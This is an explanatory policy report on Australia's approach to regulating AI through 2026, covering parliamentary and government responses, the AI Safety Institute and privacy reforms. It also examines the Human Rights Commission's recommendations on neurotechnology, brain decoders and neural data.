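The Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence published its report, *Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, in November 2024, with 13 recommendations. The majority of the Labor-chaired committee wanted an AI Act in line with option three. They also wanted a definition of high-risk AI that combined principles with a non-exhaustive list. The list would include general-purpose models, and the definition would cover AI that affects people's rights at work. The majority did not recommend an AI Commissioner.

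The Commission had asked the Department for the same kind of Act and definition a month earlier. This is weak evidence of the Commission's influence, because both ideas were already options for discussion in the Department's paper. Many others had also responded to the paper. *Taking responsibility* (Ornelas, Gordon and Mellis, 2024) counted 275 published submissions by 17 October.

Two senators from the Coalition, the conservative opposition, disagreed with the majority. McGrath and Reynolds, in *Dissenting report*, accepted an AI Act only as a last resort, to fill gaps that amendments to existing laws could not. They argued that it would reduce productivity when growth was already weak, and cited three industry and professional bodies:

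- The Financial Services Council opposed extra red tape where an industry's own rules already reduced the risks.
- The Governance Institute of Australia said that the government could adapt company, privacy and consumer law.
- DIGI, which represents digital companies, wanted the government to clarify and strengthen existing rules before writing new ones.

The senators also thought that good principles would make a list unnecessary. They opposed the recommendation on workers' rights because not all AI used at work is high-risk, but the majority had referred only to AI that affects those rights.

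The Productivity Commission's *Regulating AI in high-risk settings* (2024) was another submission on the Department's paper. The Productivity Commission is the government's independent economic adviser and is separate from the Human Rights Commission. In an interim report in August 2025, it urged the government to pause work on the guardrails until reviews had found the gaps in existing law, and to treat AI-specific regulation as a last resort.

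Finlay took the opposite view when she spoke to Guardian Australia that month, shortly before a government meeting on productivity. She said the pursuit of productivity should not lead to discrimination, and called for new legislation, tests for bias and human oversight. She was especially concerned that automation bias would keep people from noticing discrimination.

In May 2024 the Commission had also wanted to strengthen existing laws before adding AI-specific ones, so the two bodies differed mainly on whether the reviews should finish before the government legislated. Finlay's point about discrimination is a good reason for government action, but it does not show that Australia needs a general AI law. Parliament could amend employment law to require employers to test hiring software, although it would then have to write similar rules for lenders, landlords and insurers.

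### The National AI Plan and the AI Safety Institute

The government released its National AI Plan on 2 December 2025. The plan's chapter on risk, *Keep Australians safe*, bases AI regulation on existing laws and leaves regulators responsible for AI in their own fields. IAPP's *Australia unveils AI policy roadmap* reports that this approach replaced the mandatory guardrails. The government gave businesses voluntary guidance instead and said it would regulate further if necessary.

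Opinions of the plan differed. IDM's *AI Safety Takes Backseat in National Plan* reported that Niloufer Selvadurai, a law professor at Macquarie University, welcomed the decision to look for gaps in existing law because AI has such varied uses. *Australia's national AI plan has just been released*, a critical analysis, noted that more than 75% of Australians wanted AI regulation.

The plan also included an AI Safety Institute, to which the Australian Government gave $29.8 million over four years from 2025–26. It tests the most advanced models and advises ministers and regulators on risks and gaps in the law, but has no power to regulate. *Australia's official plan for AI safety* (Bello y Villarino and Fraser, 2026) reported that the institute was still recruiting in March 2026 and that the government had scrapped a proposed advisory body of AI experts.

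The institute does some of what the Commission proposed for the AI Safety Commissioner in 2021, such as monitoring AI and giving regulators technical advice. But it is part of the Department, not an independent statutory office, and has no specific duty to protect human rights. It is more likely to have been modelled on other countries' AI safety institutes, which Australia works with through an international network, than on the Commission's proposal.

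The government formally responded to the Senate committee on 1 April 2026, restating the plan without directly accepting or rejecting the recommendation for an AI Act. In July, Rowland, Wells and colleagues announced further work on consumer, privacy and workplace protections, but no general AI Act, in *AI Consumer safety priorities*. Carolino (2026) covered the announcement on 22 July in *Australia lists consumer protection and a digital duty of care*. The ministers also promised a digital duty of care, which would require AI companies to design their products for safety and act against potential harms. This is close to the Commission's 2023 request for safeguards in chatbots, though the duty would cover much more.

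Finlay again argued for a rights-based approach in her opinion piece that month. Unions wanted stronger measures. In *AI tech pioneers' fears of AI beyond human control*, Donnelly (2026) called for a licensing regime and an effective regulator. By mid-November the government was consulting on standards for large data centres and for training the most advanced models, according to EconoTimes' *Australian Senator Urges Artist Rights and Biodiversity Safeguards in AI Push*.

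### Changes to existing laws

Parliament had already passed one reform that the Commission supported. In August 2024 it amended the Criminal Code to make clear that the offence of sharing sexual material without consent covers deepfakes. The Commission praised the change but overstated it by writing that it criminalised both creating and sharing deepfake pornography. The offence requires sharing, and a person who also made the material faces a higher maximum penalty. The government had introduced the bill in June, two months before the Commission's submission on it, so the reform did not start with the Commission.

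From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by the Privacy Act will have to state in their privacy policies what kinds of decisions affecting people's rights or interests they substantially automate, and what kinds of personal information they use to make them. This new duty applies whether or not the software uses AI, so it would cover a system like Robodebt.

It is much weaker than the notice the Commission wanted. The rejected job applicant could read in a company's policy that the company uses software to screen candidates, but it would not have to tell her that software had screened her out, or why. Most businesses with a yearly turnover of $3 million or less are exempt from the Act.

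The Attorney-General's Department had also proposed letting people request meaningful information about how an organisation makes such automated decisions. In 2026, the Australian Government was still considering this as part of its work on automated decisions in government services. A right limited to those services would not help someone rejected by a private employer.

The government is developing a common legal framework for automated decisions by federal agencies, with safeguards and transparency rules. It will cover software with or without AI, which would close the gap left by the Commission's 2023 recommendations. The government traces this work to the Robodebt Royal Commission, whose recommendations on automated decisions it accepted. In July 2026, three years after that inquiry reported, ministers still listed the framework as something to develop.

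## Why did the Commission take up neurotechnology, and what does it want changed?

The Commission began consulting on neurotechnology in 2022 and recommended changes to the law three years later. It was concerned that AI was making brain activity easier to interpret, while no Australian law expressly dealt with the consequences. In October 2022 the UN Human Rights Council asked its Advisory Committee to study the technology, and the Commission prepared a submission to that study. McCay suggested in *It's time for the Australian Law Reform Commission to look at neurotechnology* that the technology's growing commercial importance, shown by Elon Musk's investment in the implant company Neuralink, might also explain the Commission's interest.

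### How brain-computer interfaces work

A brain-computer interface connects a person's brain to a computer or another device. Some are implants, with electrodes that surgeons place on or in the brain to pick up electrical signals from nearby nerve cells. Others are wearable, such as headsets that record electrical activity through the scalp. Wearables don't require surgery, but the skull blurs the signal and each electrode picks up the combined activity of very many cells. According to the Commission, wearables dominated the consumer market in 2023.

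Neither kind records thoughts directly. Software has to work out what the signals mean, and this is where AI comes in. To let a paralysed person move a cursor, for example:

1. The person imagines moving a hand in different directions, many times, while the device records.
2. A machine-learning program, called a decoder, learns which pattern of activity goes with which direction.
3. When the person later imagines a movement, the decoder compares the new signal with the patterns it has learned and estimates the direction.
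4. The computer moves the cursor.

If the person wants to speak, a language model can help by favouring words that fit the rest of the sentence. This makes the output easier to read, but it can also make a wrong guess sound fluent.

Other devices alter the activity of the nervous system. Cochlear implants, which about a million people have received, stimulate the hearing nerve. Some devices both record and stimulate. McCay described an American implant, NeuroPace, that uses machine learning to detect the start of an epileptic seizure and stimulates the brain to prevent it.

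### From the 2023 submission to *Peace of Mind*

The Australian Human Rights Commission used neurotechnology in its July 2023 submission as an example of how AI can increase the risks of other technologies. In Recommendation 3, it asked the Department to consider AI together with such technologies. In Recommendation 4, it called for a review of the human rights risks of AI-driven neurotechnology and of the law that applied to it. Medical device, consumer and privacy law each covered part of the field, but none expressly mentioned neurotechnology.

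The submission relied on published experiments, including several on animals. In one, researchers recorded a mouse's brain activity while it ate, then stimulated the same parts of its brain to make it eat again. The Commission asked whether improved technology could control people's thoughts and actions. But experiments like this typically involve genetically altering an animal's brain cells and implanting an optical fibre in its brain, so they are weak evidence of what a consumer headset could do.

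The Commission then did much of the review itself. Its background paper *Protecting Cognition*, published in March 2024, drew on consultations with 47 people and written responses from another 22, across industry, government, regulators, universities, the law and civil society. The rights to privacy, freedom of thought and non-discrimination came up repeatedly. The Commission also found that people had no robust protection if a company stopped supporting their implants, and that long-term use of neurotechnology might have side effects on children's developing brains. Consultations like these can identify gaps in the law, but they can't measure how often people are harmed.

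The Commission also set up an expert group chaired by the former Chief Scientist Alan Finkel, according to its *Neurotechnology and Human Rights* (2024). It held a symposium with Melbourne Law School in mid-2024. The final report, *Peace of Mind* (2025), followed in October 2025 with 18 recommendations. It says the Commission heard from more than 100 people over two years. Its main argument was that governments should introduce safeguards while the technology is still being developed.

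### The brain-scan decoder

In its 2023 submission, the Commission cited a decoder that turned brain scans into words. A person in a scanner listened to a story in which the narrator got up from an air mattress and looked out of a bedroom window, expecting to see eyes but finding only darkness. In the decoder's version, the narrator walked to the window, stood on tiptoe and saw nothing. The decoder got most of the words wrong but kept much of the meaning. The Commission described this as translating "private thoughts into readable language".

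Jerry Tang, Alexander Huth and two colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin had published the study in May 2023 as *Semantic reconstruction of continuous language from non-invasive brain recordings*. They used functional MRI, which measures blood flow in the brain. Blood flow rises and falls over about ten seconds, long enough for a speaker to say more than 20 words, so the decoder could not identify words one at a time. Instead, a language model generated possible wordings, a second model predicted the person's brain response to each, and the decoder kept those whose predictions best matched the scan.

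The second model had to learn how each person's brain responded to language, so three participants each listened to 16 hours of stories in the scanner to train it. A decoder trained on other people's scans did barely better than chance. Participants could also resist the decoder by silently naming animals or telling themselves a different story.

The Commission mentioned neither the training nor the resistance. "Private thoughts" also described its example poorly, because the participant was listening to a recording. But the decoder had some success when people silently imagined telling a story, so the Commission's concern had some basis.

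In 2025, Tang and Huth greatly reduced the training needed. In *Semantic language decoding across participants and stimulus modalities*, they adapted a decoder built from other people's scans to a new person after about an hour in the scanner. The new person could watch silent films instead of listening to stories, so the method might eventually help people who have lost the ability to understand speech. The adapted decoder was less accurate than one trained longer on the person's own scans. It is also still impractical to use on someone who refuses to cooperate, because the person must lie still in an MRI machine for an hour.

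Implants now raise a more immediate privacy problem. In *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses* (2025), Erin Kunz and colleagues decoded sentences that people with paralysis only imagined saying, with up to 74% accuracy and a vocabulary of 125,000 words. The implants also picked up some inner speech the researchers had not asked for, such as silent counting. The team tested a safeguard that kept the system locked until the user thought of a password, which it recognised more than 98% of the time. This study supports the Commission's argument about early safeguards better than the scanner study did in 2023.

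### What people with paralysis stand to gain and lose

The same research could restore people's speech. The Commission's 2023 submission also described Nathan Copeland, who was paralysed in a car accident and has an implant that lets him control a robotic arm and feel touch through it. He has used the technology to play video games and shake hands with Barack Obama. McCay warned that heavy-handed regulation could put benefits like these at risk.

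The Commission argued that the size of the benefit also creates a danger. Someone offered a way to speak again will find it hard to refuse the company's terms, and may depend on the company for as long as they use the device. In 2023, *MIT Technology Review* reported the case of Rita Leggett, an Australian whose implant warned her of epileptic seizures. It was removed against her wishes after its maker ran out of money. Somebody still had to pay to maintain the device, so a clearer consent form would not have solved her problem.

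### Mental privacy and freedom of thought

The Commission based its argument on two articles of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. Article 17 protects people from arbitrary or unlawful interference with their privacy. Thoughts used to be private because nobody could measure them, and the Commission argued that neurotechnology removes this protection. For example, an employer might monitor workers' concentration, or a company might infer customers' political views and use those views to sell them things.

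The Commission called brain data more sensitive than any other personal data. That may become true, but for now a person's messages and search history probably reveal more about their politics than a consumer headset can. Finlay pointed out in *The next hack target isn't your phone, it's your mind* that people can't change their neural data as they can a phone number. They can't change their DNA either, and privacy law already treats that as sensitive.

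Article 18 protects freedom of thought. The Commission followed UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, in stressing the freedom to think without anyone monitoring or altering one's thoughts. This is a more literal meaning than the freedom to express beliefs, which is how people often understand the right. A pupil whose school uses a headset to check that she is paying attention loses some of this freedom to think, even though she can still say what she likes.

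It matters which of the two rights applies. A government can justify interfering with privacy if it has a good enough reason, such as solving a murder. The Covenant also lets governments limit how people act on their beliefs, but not thought itself. If scanning a suspect's brain interferes with freedom of thought, no reason can justify it. The UN Human Rights Committee, which interprets the Covenant, had not addressed neurotechnology in its general guidance on Article 18, and in 2025 the Commission recommended that it do so.

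That guidance would have to define what counts as a thought. According to the OAIC, more than 5,000 organisations use LifeBand, a headband that detects fatigue and alerts both the worker and the manager. If drowsiness counted as thought, the absolute protection might rule out safety uses that the Commission accepts.

### New rights or existing ones?

Some scholars and campaigners want new "neurorights". *On Neurorights* (Ienca, 2021) defines these broadly as principles of freedom or entitlement that concern a person's brain and mind. The Commission wrote in 2023 that neurotechnology might require the world to rethink its approach to human rights. But its main recommendations in 2025 would apply existing rights through UN guidance and ordinary legislation, rather than create a separate neuroright.

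The European Institute of Bioethics' *Brain-Computer Interfaces (BCIs)* goes further, recommending that the European Union reconsider its fundamental rights to include neurorights. Chile amended its constitution in 2021, partly to deal with neurotechnology. Guido Girardi, a politician who had championed the amendment, brought the first case that followed, against Emotiv, a headset company that began in Australia. In 2023, Chile's Supreme Court ordered the company to delete his brain data.

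Supporters of new rights can argue that the drafters of the existing treaties did not have brain decoders in mind, and that courts have rarely tested freedom of thought. But a new treaty could take many years to negotiate, and it might imply that existing rights do not protect the mind. The choice between new and existing rights matters less in Australia, where people could not rely on either kind of treaty right in court without a domestic law, so the Commission's focus on legislation was sensible.

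### The 2025 recommendations

The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Cutting edge report calls for urgent action on neurotechnology and human rights* (2025) and a summary held by the OAIC set out the main proposals:

- **Design:** developers should build human rights protections into every stage of their work.
- **Privacy:** the law should explicitly protect neural data. The government should set dates for the privacy reforms it has already agreed to, and fund guidance on how the Privacy Act applies to neurotechnology.
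- **Consent:** companies should obtain meaningful, informed consent and write their privacy policies in plain English.
- **Marketing:** Parliament should ban neuromarketing, the use of brain data to study or influence people's choices, in political advertising, polling and consumer marketing.
- **Work:** employers should not use neurotechnology except to address the most serious safety risks in high-risk industries, after consulting workers and unions.
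- **Consumer products:** a specialist agency should set safety standards and regulate companies.
- **Criminal justice:** governments should suspend the use of neurotechnology until the Australian Law Reform Commission has inquired into when, if ever, it is appropriate.
- **Armed forces:** the military should regularly review AI-driven devices for compliance with international law, and publish the reviews where national security allows.
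- **Children:** organisations should show how they have put children's best interests first, and the government should assess the effect on children's rights when it legislates.
- **Older people and people with disability:** policy should put their interests at its centre, with stronger safeguards against discrimination and coercion.

The workplace rule makes a reasonable distinction. A mine could still use a headband to detect when a truck driver was falling asleep, but an office could not use one to check whether staff were concentrating.

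The criminal justice proposal has two practical weaknesses. The Law Reform Commission needs a request from the Attorney-General to begin an inquiry, so the temporary suspension could last indefinitely if no request came. The states, which run most of Australia's police forces and prisons, would also have to agree to the suspension.

McCay noted that an American company, Brainwave Science, already markets a brain-monitoring headset for interrogations. He also imagined an offender offering to keep an anger-controlling implant switched on instead of going to jail. A suspension would presumably rule out that bargain. Some offenders might want it, though a choice between prison and a brain implant is hardly free. In October 2026, the UN Secretary-General called for a narrower measure, a ban on coercive and abusive uses, according to Global Issues' *Could your brain data be used against you?* (2026).

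### Reception

Legal commentators welcomed the project. McCay wrote in early 2024 that the Commission was right to lead, but he wanted the Law Reform Commission to examine contracts, negligence and employment as well as criminal law. QLS Proctor's *Laws needed to protect our thoughts* (2025) reported the final recommendations without criticism and called the study a world first. The Commission itself claimed only that no other national human rights institution had produced such a report. The UN Advisory Committee had already published its study in 2024.

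A 2024 commentary carried by SBS cited the background paper and called for an inquiry into how companies collect children's neural data. The Privacy Act protects people of every age, but it sets no age at which children can make their own privacy decisions, which makes it harder to tell whose consent a company needs. The commentary wrongly argued that this gap leaves children outside the Act.

International bodies have taken similar steps. Global Issues' *Mind over machine* (2025) reported that UNESCO's member states adopted non-binding guidance on the ethics of neurotechnology in November 2025. The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, published a paper on governing neural data in October 2026, which LaCasse covered in *New OECD report examines neural data governance issues*. Both organisations had worked on the subject before *Peace of Mind*, so neither step is evidence of the Commission's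 influence.

### Does privacy law now cover neural data?

The Privacy Act doesn't name neural data but may already cover some of it. In 2023, OAIC staff told the Commission that this data could be personal information if it related to an identifiable person, and sensitive information if it was also health information. Companies generally need consent to collect sensitive information. A clinic's recording of a patient's seizures would clearly be sensitive information, but a gaming headset's measure of concentration might not be.

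The federal government published a draft privacy bill on 31 August 2026. *Modernising Australia's privacy laws for the digital age* (Attorney-General's Department, 2026) presents the bill as a response to risks from AI and wearable devices such as smart glasses. The bill came from a long-running review of the Privacy Act, not from *Peace of Mind*.

The Attorney-General's Department's *Privacy Amendment (Personal Data Protection) Bill 2026* (2026) would add precise location tracking and genomic information to the list of sensitive information, but not neural data, so the Commission's request for explicit protection remains unmet.

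A company might sell a headset that measures concentration during games, and link the recordings to customers' names. If the recordings are not health information, the company would not need consent to collect them just because software could be used to infer political opinions from them. It would need consent once it recorded or used such an inference, but by then it might have years of recordings.

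The bill would also require any collection, use or disclosure of personal information to be "fair and reasonable in the circumstances", a test that the Commission supported and OAIC staff had recommended for neurotechnology. Companies would have to consider whether customers would expect the practice, whether less data would be enough, and what was best for any child involved.

The company would also need consent to sell the recordings. Finlay had cited a study in which 24 of 30 neurotechnology companies could sell users' neural data under their existing privacy practices. The figure does not measure how many companies sold data, but the consent rule would directly address the risk of sale without consent.

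A good definition of neural data in the bill would remove much of the remaining doubt. California and Colorado both added neural data to their privacy laws in 2024, but Colorado's law covers it only when a company uses it, or intends to use it, to identify someone. Data from a headset that tracks its owner's mood could fall outside that definition. Antonopoulos wrote in *Neural data as the newest frontier in data privacy* (November 2026) that new laws in this field often raise more questions than they answer.

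The Australian government took submissions on its bill until 18 September 2026. The Attorney-General's Department's *Privacy Reform* describes the bill as subject to further consideration. The accompanying consultation paper seeks views on further measures for wearable surveillance devices, such as smart glasses and ear buds.
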